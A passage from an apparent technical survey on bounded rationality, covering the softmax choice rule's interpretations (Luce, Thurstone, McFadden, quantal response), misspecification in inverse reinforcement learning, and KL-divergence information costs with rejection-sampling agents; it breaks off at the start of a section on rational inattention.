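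An adversary picks the actions in this proof, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that rescaling the agent's predictions to sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments. Meulemans and colleagues obtain a grain of truth for their own agents with constructions such as a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. These constructions show that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle for agents with unlimited computing power.

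## The softmax rule and what its temperature means

Psychologists, economists, game theorists and computer scientists arrived at the softmax rule in different ways. They disagree about why an agent's choices vary, so each field interprets β differently. Most use the version with a uniform default policy, in which P(x) is proportional to exp(βU(x)).

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from a condition on choice probabilities alone. The condition is that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. If a diner picks soup three times as often as salad when those are the only dishes, the ratio must still be three to one after the restaurant adds pasta. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

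Let T be the full set of options and P_T(i) the probability of choosing option i from it. On any smaller menu S, the axiom requires the same ratios as on T, so the probabilities on S must be those on T rescaled to sum to one:

P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ_{j in S} P_T(j)

Each option therefore has a fixed positive weight v(i), and the agent chooses it with probability proportional to that weight. Because the weights are positive, we can pick any positive β and define U(i) = (1/β) log v(i). Then v(i) = exp(βU(i)), so the choice rule is softmax.

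In this argument, β only sets the unit of measurement, like the choice between metres and feet. The argument involves no noise, error or attempt to maximise anything.

The axiom makes predictions that can fail. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, derives the prediction that odds multiply across choices between pairs. If someone prefers A to B with odds of 3 to 1 and B to C with odds of 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Choices from a single menu can't test the axiom, because some set of weights will fit any positive probabilities. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* points out that the two standard tests need data from every menu or from every pair, which most experiments and surveys do not collect. Ten options, for example, allow 1,013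 menus of two or more. The paper supplies a test that works with whatever menus a researcher has.

### Noise in the agent's valuations

An older theory places the randomness inside the agent. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that an option makes a slightly different impression on a person each time, and that the person picks whichever option makes the strongest impression. The agent chooses the option i that maximises U(i) + ε(i), where ε(i) is random noise, independent for each option.

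Thurstone assumed that the noise was normally distributed. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley later showed that softmax follows exactly if the noise instead has a double exponential distribution, one of the extreme-value distributions that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities:

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx))

Yellott's version of the proof turns the choice into a race. Let Y(i) be the waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of one per second. Then −(1/β) log Y(i) has the double exponential distribution above. Writing v(i) for exp(βU(i)), the agent's momentary valuation of option i is

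U(i) + ε(i) = (1/β) log [v(i) / Y(i)]

This is largest for the option with the smallest Y(i)/v(i), which is the waiting time for an event with rate v(i). It is as if each option had an alarm clock, with better options set to ring at a higher rate, and the agent took the option whose clock rang first. The probability that clock i rings at some time t, while all the others are still silent, is

∫₀^∞ v(i) exp(−v(i)t) × Π_{j≠i} exp(−v(j)t) dt = v(i) / Σⱼ v(j)

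In this derivation, a higher β means less noise. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. For two options that differ in utility by 1, this is larger than the difference at β = 1 but only 0.26 at β = 5, so the better option's share of choices rises from 73% to 99%.

The shape of the noise matters little for choices between two options, where normal noise leads to nearly the same predictions as double exponential noise. Yellott proved that some other distributions produce exactly the same probabilities for pairs as the double exponential. Only the double exponential produces the softmax probabilities when there are three options.

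Yellott also found a weaker condition than Luce's axiom that leads to the double exponential distribution. If someone is choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and each drink is replaced with k identical copies, the total probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Among models with independent noise of Thurstone's kind, only those with double exponential noise guarantee this. The best of k independent draws from that distribution follows the same distribution shifted up by (log k)/β, so copying helps every drink equally.

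### Variety in tastes

The economist Daniel McFadden used the same mathematics to model people who make no mistakes. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, he describes a household that compares homes by price, schools, travel time and other features and chooses the best one. The noise stands for features that affect the decision but that the researcher has not observed. In an article for Access Magazine, McFadden attributed choice probabilities to the distribution of tastes in a population. People have different tipping points, so a change in the cost of an option makes only some of them switch.

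In this model, β reflects how much of people's reasons the researcher has measured. If a new survey recorded the noise level of each street, the model would explain more of the variation in their choices and the fitted β would rise, even though people would be deciding no better than before.

A single agent may also value randomness in its behaviour for its own sake. If it receives a bonus of 1/β for each nat of entropy, −Σ P(x) log P(x), softmax is its best policy. With options worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, always choosing the better one gives a total of 1, while choosing it 73% of the time gives 0.73 in expected utility and 0.58 in bonus, or 1.31 in total. The same calculation describes an agent that loses utility for each nat of information it uses, with β setting the size of the loss.

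### Exploration and skill

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, designers add randomness because an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated value may never discover that it has underestimated another. A softmax agent also tries the alternatives, and it tries those with higher estimates more often. For example, with estimates of 10, 9 and 0 and β = 1, it picks the first option 73% of the time and the second 27%, but the third only about once in 30,000 choices. A simpler method, which picks at random on a fixed share of trials, would try the third option as often as the second.

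Here β is a setting the designer controls, and designers often start it low and increase it as the agent's estimates improve. A low setting doesn't mean the estimates are poor. The right setting also depends on the units of reward. If the designer switches from euros to cents, β has to fall by a factor of 100 to keep the behaviour the same. Softmax ignores how uncertain each estimate is, which makes it a crude way to explore. Language models use a similar setting to choose tokens, called temperature, which corresponds to 1/β.

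Game theorists use softmax to model error. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, players respond to expected payoffs with some noise. The most common version uses softmax for this response, so players make a mistake less often when it lowers their expected payoff more. Each player has correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action, including their mistakes.

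Consider a game in which Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 4 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails. Bob wins 1 if their choices differ. If Ann plays heads with probability p and Bob with probability q, Ann expects 4q from heads and 1 − q from tails, while Bob expects 1 − p from heads and p from tails. In the Nash equilibrium, p is 1/2 and q is 1/5. Strangely, Ann's large prize for matching on heads has no effect on how often she plays heads. It only makes Bob avoid them. The quantal response equilibrium solves

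p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(5q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p)))

At β = 1, Ann plays heads 72% of the time and Bob 39%, so the prize does attract Ann. At β = 10, the figures are 57% and 21%, close to the Nash equilibrium. In this model, β measures skill, meaning how reliably a player picks the action with the higher expected payoff. But the model also assumes that players have correct beliefs about how their opponents play, which is a strong assumption for players who choose imperfectly. If real players misjudge their opponents, the fitted β will partly reflect those mistaken beliefs.

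One can sometimes tell these meanings apart by changing the situation. An agent that is told its next choice is its last should stop exploring and take the best option, whereas an agent that makes errors will go on making them. Having people choose again helps separate noise from differences in taste. If 73% of people choose the train because their tastes differ, each person should make the same choice tomorrow. If each person's valuations fluctuate independently from day to day, only 61% of people will.

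### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Textbooks now illustrate the objection with buses, but Debreu's own example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and two performances of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors (Blavatskyy, 2024, *Debreu's choice model*).

Suppose a traveller values a train and a bus equally and takes each half of the time. The bus company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. Softmax gives each option a probability of 1/3, so the train's share falls from 50% to 33%. One would expect the train to keep its half and the two buses to share the other half. Changing β doesn't help, because options of equal utility get equal probabilities at every β.

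In the noise model, the problem arises because each bus gets its own independent draw of noise, which gives buses two chances at a high draw. Adding the second bus has the same effect as raising the utility of the first by (log 2)/β, or 0.69 at β = 1. But whatever the traveller happens to like or dislike about one bus today should apply equally to the other. The error cancels out in the coffee, tea and milk example because every option gains the same number of copies, whereas here only the bus is copied.

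McFadden accepted that the axiom is implausible when options share unobserved features, although it makes estimation much easier. For example, if the axiom holds, a researcher can study the housing market using a random sample of the available homes instead of all of them. His solution for similar options was the nested logit model, which groups them and allows their noise to be correlated. If s measures the similarity of the two buses, from 0 for independent noise to 1 for identical noise, the train's share in the example is

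P(train) = 1 / (1 + 2^(1−s))

This equals 1/3 at s = 0 and 0.41 at s = 0.5, and approaches 1/2 as s approaches 1. The researcher can estimate s from data but has to decide which options belong together.

Other models change the axiom. Blavatskyy keeps Luce's formula for pairs but replaces it for larger menus, while Faro's *The Luce model with replicas* (2023) allows some options to count as copies of others. A default policy can also solve the problem. If the default gives the train 1/2 and each bus 1/4, softmax with equal utilities returns those probabilities, but whoever sets the default has to know that the buses are the same. An agent whose payoff falls as it uses more attention can avoid the problem without such help, because it gains nothing by telling identical buses apart.

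The objection also applies to artificial agents, whose designers decide what counts as a separate action. If a program has one command for archiving an email and two equivalent commands for deleting it, and assigns all three the same value, it will delete the email two thirds of the time when it chooses among the commands by softmax.

### What choices cannot reveal

Softmax probabilities depend on β and utility only through their product. An agent with β = 1 that values two options at 2 and 0 picks the better one 88% of the time. So does an agent with β = 2 that values them at 1 and 0. We therefore can't distinguish a strong preference with a lot of noise from a weak preference with little noise, however much choice data we have. Adding the same constant to every utility also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

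In a bandit task, researchers usually measure utility in points and then compare fitted values of β across agents. If one group of people has a lower β than another, its members may be choosing more randomly, or they may care less about points. The comparison is valid only if a point is worth the same to everyone.

A default policy Q adds another ambiguity, because the weight of an option x is then Q(x) exp(βU(x)). An agent that chooses an option 73% of the time may prefer it or may have a habit of choosing it. Experimenters can separate the two by changing the rewards and checking whether the agent's choices change too.

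Inferring even the sign of a preference from choices requires assuming the sign of β. An agent with β = −1, which tends to choose what it likes least, behaves exactly like an agent with β = 1 and the opposite tastes. Almost everyone reasonably assumes that β is positive. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring simple explanations is not enough to let us use the same data to learn both an agent's goals and how it chooses.

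### Inferring an agent's goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for working out what an agent wants from what it does. The observer looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each step the agent can take, that would explain the agent's behaviour. To do this, the observer needs a model of how rewards lead to actions, and softmax is one of the most common. Let W(s, a) be the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The model assumes

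P(a | s) = exp(βW(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βW(s, b))

A Bayesian observer can use this formula as the likelihood of each action. Suppose a warehouse robot comes to a junction with a charging station on the left and a loading bay on the right, and the observer thinks it is equally likely to want to charge or to load. If the robot wants to charge, left is worth 1 and right 0. If it wants to load, the values are reversed. Each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of charging by exp(β), and each right turn divides them by the same amount. After three left turns and one right turn, the odds are exp(2β). An observer who assumes β = 1 is 88% sure that the robot wants to charge, while one who assumes β = 5 gives odds of 22,000 to 1.

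An observer who assumed that the robot always acts optimally couldn't explain its behavior, because neither goal allows both left and right turns. Softmax makes room for occasional mistakes, which is a large part of its appeal. But it treats mistakes as independent of one another, and worse mistakes as rarer. Many mistakes don't fit this pattern. If the robot had no preference but turned left 73% of the time out of habit, an observer assuming β = 1 would conclude that left was worth 1 more than right, and more data would only make the observer more certain.

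### When the observer's model is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of the agent an observer can tolerate. They assume unlimited data, so the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action. Any remaining error in what the observer infers comes from its assumptions, and more data cannot remove it.

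Assuming perfect optimality is the most fragile choice, because it tolerates no error in the model. An observer who assumes softmax still infers a reward function with the correct optimal policies when the agent's probabilities don't follow softmax, as long as the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action in each state most often.

However, an observer may also need to know how the agent would rank imperfect policies, for example to decide what to give up when not everything is achievable. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong value of β is the only error in the softmax model that still leaves the inferred ranking correct. Because of the ambiguity between β and utility, a wrong β scales all the rewards equally and leaves their order unchanged. With limited data, as in the warehouse, a wrong β can still make the observer far too confident or not confident enough.

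The agent must also have the same β in every state. Imagine an assistant that handles two equally common types of request. A correct answer is worth 1 for the first type and 2 for the second. The assistant works carefully on the first type, with β = 4, and hurries through the second, with β = 1, so it gets 98% of the first type right and 88% of the second. An observer who assumes a single β concludes that the first type matters twice as much as the second, when it matters half as much. The observer correctly infers that the assistant prefers correct answers on both types, but if forced to choose between them on the assistant's behalf, would wrongly sacrifice the second.

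Identical options cause a similar error. If the traveller takes the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, an observer using softmax with β = 1 infers that the train is worth 0.69 more than a bus, even though the traveller is indifferent. Other researchers have found that when the observer is mistaken about which options an agent was choosing from, the effect on this kind of inference can sometimes be catastrophic.

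These results concern whether the observer gets the agent's goals exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong the observer can be. They measured the distance between two reward functions from 0 (the same ranking of all policies) to 1 (opposite rankings), and found that very small mistakes in the observer's model of the agent can produce large errors in the inferred reward function.

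Some of the difficulty comes from agents that behave almost randomly, because two of them can have opposite preferences and still act almost identically. At β = 1, an agent that values two options at 0.01 and 0 picks the first 50.25% of the time, and an agent with the values swapped picks it 49.75% of the time. An observer would need about 160,000 choices before the first agent's preference stood out from chance by two standard errors. Skalse and Abate proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including softmax, can guarantee a roughly correct estimate of the reward when the observed policy differs slightly from the one the model predicts.

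Choices reveal only the product of β and utility, so an agent that chooses almost at random may care little about the outcome, or it may care a great deal and choose badly. If it cares little, mistaking its preferences arguably does little harm, but the distance measure doesn't reflect this because it ignores how strong a preference is.

A slightly wrong discount factor can also mislead the observer. Agents in these models usually value a reward t steps away at γᵗ times its full amount, where γ, the discount factor, is just below 1. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, because the additions cancel over time, apart from a constant that depends only on where the agent starts.

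Suppose the agent's γ is 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99. The observer then regards an addition of 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as harmless, but for the agent it amounts to a harmless part plus a genuine reward:

0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

If Φ is 1,000 in one state and zero elsewhere, the observer may infer a reward function that gives the agent a bonus of 10 every time it enters that state, even though the agent has no interest in going there. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny difference between the two discount factors can lead to a large error.

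Mistakes about how the world works have similar consequences. Suppose a robot checks a shelf for a rare part half the time. Under softmax, this means it is indifferent between checking and not checking. If checking takes 1 unit of effort and the part is there 10% of the time, the part must be worth 10 units to the robot. An observer who thinks the part is there only 5% of the time will infer a value of 20. An observer who is right about the shelf will make the same kind of error if the robot's own beliefs are wrong, so inferring what an agent wants requires knowing what it believes.

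Skalse and Abate proved that these problems can occur, but they did not prove that they usually do. Their examples of failure may involve strange reward functions that a sensible prior would exclude. For instance, if the observer knows that only one kind of step earns a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Such restrictions help only if the true reward function satisfies them. Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning with caution, checking the inferred rewards and combining them with other sources of information.

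An observer can often put an artificial agent in the same situation thousands of times and measure its choice probabilities more precisely than is possible with people. This reduces sampling error, but a good softmax fit still doesn't show that the agent actually chooses that way, because softmax can match any policy that gives every action a positive probability. The observer can also change the available options, the stakes or the information the agent receives, and check whether the same reward function still predicts its choices.

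## Softmax choice from a price on information

Ortega and colleagues derive the softmax rule from the effort of finding a good option. If an agent is penalized in proportion to the KL divergence of its policy from a default policy, softmax is its best policy. They begin by arguing for this form of penalty.

### What a search costs

The theory treats deliberation as a blind search. The agent draws at random from a large set of possibilities, which has no order it could exploit, until it hits a target. If the target makes up a share p of the set, the search takes 1/p draws on average, so a target that covers 1% of the set takes an average of 100 draws.

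Ortega and colleagues assume that the cost of such a search depends only on p and falls as p rises, because larger targets are easier to hit. They also assume that the cost adds up over stages, so narrowing the set to a subset and then to the target costs as much as going straight to the target.

Shares multiply over stages. For example, a fifth of a half of the set is a tenth of the set. The cost f therefore has to satisfy

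f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)

and the only decreasing functions that do so are

f(p) = −(1/β) log p, with β > 0

Ortega and Braun (2010) prove a version of this result in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, using the method Claude Shannon used to derive entropy. For any two probabilities p and q below 1 and every whole number n, there is an m such that pⁿ lies between qᵐ⁺¹ and qᵐ. Taking logarithms shows that log p / log q lies between m/n and (m + 1)/n. Additivity gives f(pⁿ) = n f(p), and f is decreasing, so f(p) / f(q) lies between the same bounds. The two ratios differ by at most 1/n for every n, so they are equal, and f(p) is a fixed multiple of log p.

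The cost is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, 1/p. This follows from the assumption of additivity. Suppose one option in 100 is acceptable, and the agent can first look for a group that contains a tenth of the options and then search within it, where one in ten is acceptable. The two stages take about 20 draws in total, while a single search takes 100. If each draw had a fixed cost, the staged search would cost about a fifth as much. Under the logarithmic rule, both searches cost (log 100)/β, because the cost depends only on how far the agent narrows down its options.

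### From search cost to free energy

To apply this to choice, imagine the default policy as a box of tickets, each naming one option, with a share Q(x) naming option x. Deliberation discards some of the tickets, and the agent draws its choice from the rest. If a share a(x) of option x's tickets survives, and a share p of all tickets, the new choice probability is

P(x) = Q(x) a(x) / p

Solving for p and taking logarithms gives the cost of the whole search:

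−(1/β) log p = −(1/β) log a(x) + (1/β) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

This holds for every option the agent might choose, so it also holds for the average over options, weighted by P. Writing c(x) for −(1/β) log a(x), the cost specific to option x, we get

total cost = Σₓ P(x) c(x) + (1/β) KL(P ‖ Q)

Ortega and colleagues then define the utility of an option as a constant minus c(x), so an option is worth more if more of its tickets survive. Minimising the total cost is then the same as maximising

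F(P) = Σₓ P(x) U(x) − (1/β) KL(P ‖ Q)

This is the free energy of the decision. The name comes from thermodynamics, but *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) points out that only the form of the optimisation problem carries over, and that the agent has no literal temperature.

Defining utility through search is the most questionable step. It assumes that an agent's tendency to choose something reveals how much it wants it, which fails for an agent with bad habits. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, instead take utilities as given and let the agent maximise expected utility subject to an upper limit on cost. A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a price per unit of cost, and if the cost is KL divergence, the result is the same free energy. A looser limit corresponds to a higher β. One can therefore reject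 the definition of utility and keep softmax, as long as one accepts KL divergence as the cost.

To find the best policy, let Z = Σₓ Q(x) exp(βU(x)) and let P* be the softmax policy, P*(x) = Q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z. Then

U(x) = (1/β) log [P*(x) / Q(x)] + (1/β) log Z

and substituting this into the free energy gives

F(P) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(P ‖ P*)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The free energy therefore has a single maximum, at P = P*, where it equals (1/β) log Z.

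### Three options at β = 2

Suppose an agent has three options with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, a uniform default policy and β = 2. The weights exp(βU) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones.

| Policy | Choice probabilities | Expected utility | KL divergence (nats) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
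| Default | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Softmax | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Always the best option | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.45 |

At this price of information, always choosing the best option is worse than following the default policy without deliberating. It becomes better only when β exceeds 2.2.

The free energy is also the decision's value to the agent. The agent should take a guaranteed payoff of 0.7 over the three options, even though choosing among them would give it 0.79 on average. Gottwald and Braun conclude that an agent choosing among decision problems should compare their free energies instead of their expected utilities.

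### Choosing by rejection sampling

Calculating softmax probabilities from the formula requires the utility of every option, which is exactly what a bounded agent can't afford. But the agent needs only one choice, so it is enough to draw a single sample from P*. Ortega and colleagues use a standard method called rejection sampling. Let U* be the highest utility any option has. The agent draws an option x from its default policy and accepts it with probability

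exp(β(U(x) − U*))

If it rejects the option, it draws again, and it continues until it accepts one.

On any one draw, the probability that the agent draws x and accepts it is Q(x) exp(β(U(x) − U*)). Summing over the options gives the probability that the draw ends the search:

p = Σₓ Q(x) exp(β(U(x) − U*)) = Z exp(−βU*)

Given that a draw ends the search, the probability that the choice is x is the ratio of these two quantities, Q(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, which is the softmax probability. The draws are independent, so this holds whichever draw ends the search.

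In the example, the agent always accepts the best option, accepts the middle one 37% of the time and accepts the worst 14% of the time. Each draw ends the search with probability (1 + 0.37 + 0.14)/3, or about one half, so the agent needs about two draws on average. Seven draws are enough for a 99% chance of reaching a decision. As β grows, the agent accepts the other two options less often. The average approaches three draws, because in the limit the agent accepts only the best option, which the default policy proposes a third of the time.

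The number of draws does not depend directly on the number of options. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies with a uniform default and utilities equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. With these utilities, an agent with β = 10 needs about 19 draws and gets an expected utility of 0.89. At β = 100 it needs about 199 draws and gets 0.99. A perfect maximiser would have to check all million policies. The agent can also inspect many options at once, because it can decide whether each is acceptable without comparing it with the others.

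### Is KL divergence a measure of computation?

The sampler's own workload differs from the KL divergence. The logarithm of the expected number of draws equals

KL(P* ‖ Q) + β(U* − expected utility)

In the three-option example this is 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69, the logarithm of 2. KL divergence accounts for less than half of it.

Softmax also doesn't give the highest expected utility for a given average number of draws. Suppose the agent always accepts the best option, accepts the middle option half the time and never accepts the worst. It still needs two draws on average, but its expected utility is 0.83 instead of 0.79. In general, an agent penalized for each draw should accept every option above a cut-off and none below it, much like Simon's satisficing. Softmax is optimal when the penalty is on KL divergence instead.

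KL divergence is even more loosely related to running time. Finding one entry among 1,024 equally likely ones always has a KL divergence of 10 bits. A program can find the entry with about 10 comparisons if the list is sorted, by halving the list each time, but checking the entries of an unsorted list one by one takes about 512 comparisons on average.

Gottwald and Braun answer that KL divergence measures a minimum cost. They consider f-divergences, a broad family of costs that includes KL divergence, and prove that making a decision in one step never costs less than making it in stages. For most of these costs, well-chosen stages can lower the total. KL divergence is the only one, up to a scaling factor, for which the total is the same however the decision is divided. They therefore interpret it as the part of the cost that no strategy can remove, like the ten comparisons in the sorted list.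 They say their results support this interpretation, but they leave open whether every cost in the family is a multiple of KL divergence plus an avoidable extra.

Even as a minimum, the KL divergence covers only the work of selecting an option. Ortega and colleagues assume in their basic example that the agent can look up the utility of any option in a fixed number of steps. In Savage's bet on a digit of π, going from a uniform default to the right answer has a KL divergence of 3.3 bits, whether the bet is on the tenth digit or the trillionth. The theory suits an agent that has many options and can check each one with little computation, but it is of little use for an agent with a few options whose values take long to calculate.

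Other theories place the penalty elsewhere. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes models by Halpern and Pass and by Alaoui and Penta, in which the agent chooses an algorithm, or decides whether to keep reasoning, by weighing the expected improvement against the penalty. *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (2026) keeps KL divergence but applies it to the agent's internal states, on the grounds that comparing actions systematically underestimates the penalty. *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain* (2025) treats information and resources as separate quantities and defines an agent's efficiency as the information it gains per unit of time, money or energy. This avoids assuming an exchange rate between them but requires measuring both.

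The best-known evidence for a price on information comes from William Hick's experiments, in which people's average reaction time rose roughly in proportion to the information needed to pick the right response. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) simulate an agent that learns to cross small grids with holes or a cliff. Its reaction time in each square is a constant plus a multiple of the KL divergence from its default policy. When Wu and Sims raised the price of information, the agent became fast in most of the grid but stayed slow where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as next to a hole. This is a plausible prediction about people and animals, but it doesn't show that KL divergence tracks computation, because Wu and Sims built the relation between KL divergence and reaction time into the model, chose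 its two constants arbitrarily and did not compare the results with measured times.

Work on language models shows how a penalty on information can differ from a penalty on computation. Developers often penalise a model for long chains of reasoning, which take more computation. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) proposes penalising each token according to how surprising it is, instead of penalising length. A predictable token then adds almost no penalty, although generating it takes about as much computation as generating a surprising one. To test KL divergence as a measure of computation, one would have to record the time or energy a program uses for each choice and check whether it rises with the divergence when the task stays the same.

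Replacing KL divergence with another measure changes the choice rule. For example, *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) also considers the Pearson chi-squared divergence, Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x). With this divergence, an option's probability rises linearly with its utility and can reach zero. In the three-option example, an agent with β = 4 would choose the options with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, whereas softmax would still give the worst option a probability of 1.6%. Choice data can therefore help distinguish the two rules. In the related problem of acquiring costly information about the world, *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) fitted a family of cost functions to people's choices and found that the best-fitting one was far from KL divergence.

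### One number for many limits

The assumption that β can represent every limit on the agent fails for a simple time limit. Suppose an agent has time to look at only two options, drawn independently from a uniform default policy, and takes the better one. In the three-option example, it chooses the best, middle and worst options with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Under softmax, the equal gaps between the utilities would make the ratios between successive probabilities equal. Here the ratios are 5/3 and 3, so no value of β fits.

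Gottwald and Braun define an elementary computation as a small shift of probability from one option to another that the agent already favours at least as much, relative to its default policy. They define a cost function as any measure that increases with every such shift. Raising β in the softmax rule increases all of these measures, so if two softmax agents face the same task with the same default policy, the one with the higher β has used more resources by any of them. This ranks softmax agents by resource use, but it doesn't mean that an agent with limited time or memory will use softmax.

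Some limits also rule out policies altogether. For example, an agent that cannot tell the middle option from the worst must choose both equally often, while softmax does so only at β = 0. Gottwald and Braun allow for such cases by restricting the policies the agent can choose from. The best policy in the restricted set may not be the softmax policy for the original options.

### Where the default policy comes from

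The free energy takes the default policy as given, although the default affects both the choice and the information it requires. Choosing an option with certainty requires 13.8 nats if its default probability is one in a million, but only 0.7 nats if it is one half.

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, ask which default is best for an agent that faces several tasks. The best default is the average of the policies the agent ends up using, weighted by how often each task occurs. Those policies depend on the default, so one has to solve for both together. One way is to start from a guess and alternately update the policies and the default until they stop changing.

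In one of their examples, an agent faces two equally common tasks. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third gives 0.7 in both. At β = 100, the agent always picks the right specialised action, and its default policy is an even split between the two. At β = 1, it always picks the all-purpose action, which is also its default, so it uses no information about the task. The agent switches abruptly between these behaviours at a β of about 1.8. The tasks and the price of information therefore determine the default policy.

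This explains the default only if the agent, or whatever shaped it, knows how common the tasks are. The calculation also requires the utility of every action in every task, which is more work than the theory was supposed to save. The explanation makes more sense as a description of what evolution, training or long experience could produce. Wu and Sims use an approximation that takes little computation, in which the default is a running average of the agent's recent actions. Gottwald and Braun show that when an agent has to learn from data how common the tasks are, the best default uses the Bayesian posterior.

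A default policy excludes any option to which it gives zero probability, because a policy that uses the option has infinite KL divergence from the default and the sampler never proposes the option. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) adds that KL divergence ignores how similar actions are. If a driver's default gives the same small probability to turning the wheel by 1 degree and by 40 degrees, the KL penalty for switching to either is the same. A Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, would give the small correction a smaller penalty.

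### Setting the sampler's target

Rejection sampling uses the highest available utility, U*, as its target. An agent that hasn't examined every option may not know U*, but an upper bound is enough, and many tasks have an obvious one, such as a perfect score. If the target is above U*, the choice probabilities are still correct but the search takes longer. In the three-option example, raising the target from 1 to 2 increases the average number of draws from 2 to about 15.

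If the target is too low, the agent accepts every option above it without distinguishing between them. With a target of 0.5, the choice probabilities become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the agent needs only 1.3 draws on average. The target then works like an aspiration level, but the choices no longer follow softmax for the original utilities.

Some samplers don't need a target. Gottwald and Braun mention Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which reach a distribution through a series of random steps. In a standard version, the agent holds one option, draws another from the default policy and switches if the new one is better. If the new one is worse by an amount d, the agent switches with probability exp(−βd). In the example, the chance that the agent is holding the best option starts at 33% and rises to 50% after one comparison, 58% after two and 62% after three. The gap to softmax's 67% halves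 each time, so the agent gets closer to the softmax probabilities the longer it continues, but matches them exactly only in the limit.

### Who decides how long to think?

Metareasoning leads to a regress because weighing the resources that thinking uses takes thought that the calculation leaves out. Including that thought creates another problem, which takes further thought to solve. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can never take full account of its own resources, although it may still find metareasoning useful. In their alternative, the agent keeps improving its answer until something interrupts it at a moment it could not predict.

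*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes two common philosophical responses to the regress, which are to relax the norms of rationality or to judge an action by the quality of the deliberation behind it. Resource-rational analysis, a research programme in psychology, gives a more practical answer. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) adopt the standard of bounded optimality, which is set by the best program that a given architecture can run, and they treat the limits of the human mind as fixed. The researcher works out the best use of the mind's limited resources, so people don't have to solve that problem themselves.

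People still have to choose between ways of thinking. According to Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, they learn from experience to predict how well each strategy will perform and pick the one with the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. Making a quick prediction instead of another full optimisation stops the regress but occasionally leads to mistakes. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024) notes that most recent studies of metareasoning use approximate solutions or small problems. The regress is therefore a good argument against perfect metareasoning, but approximate metareasoning can still be worth the effort.

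The sampling agent faces a similar problem, because something has to set its β. Suppose each draw in the three-option example subtracts 0.1 from the agent's payoff. At β = 2, the agent averages 0.79 − 0.20 = 0.59, but with a very large β it averages 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If each draw subtracts 0.4, both settings give a negative average, and the agent should take the first option it draws, for an average of 0.10. Ortega and colleagues' sampler works for any β but doesn't find the best one. An agent that faced the same kind of choice many times could learn a good value by trial and error, as Lieder and Griffiths suggest people do with strategies.

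## Bayesian agents that pay for attention

An agent often has to decide how much to learn about the value of its options before it chooses. An employer, for example, decides how long to interview each candidate and what to ask. The economist Christopher Sims proposed modelling attention as information that an agent gives up some of its payoff to acquire, an approach called rational inattention. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies this approach to choices from a list of options. The agent in the paper updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the option that looks best, but to an observer its choices follow a softmax rule.

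### Choosing what to learn

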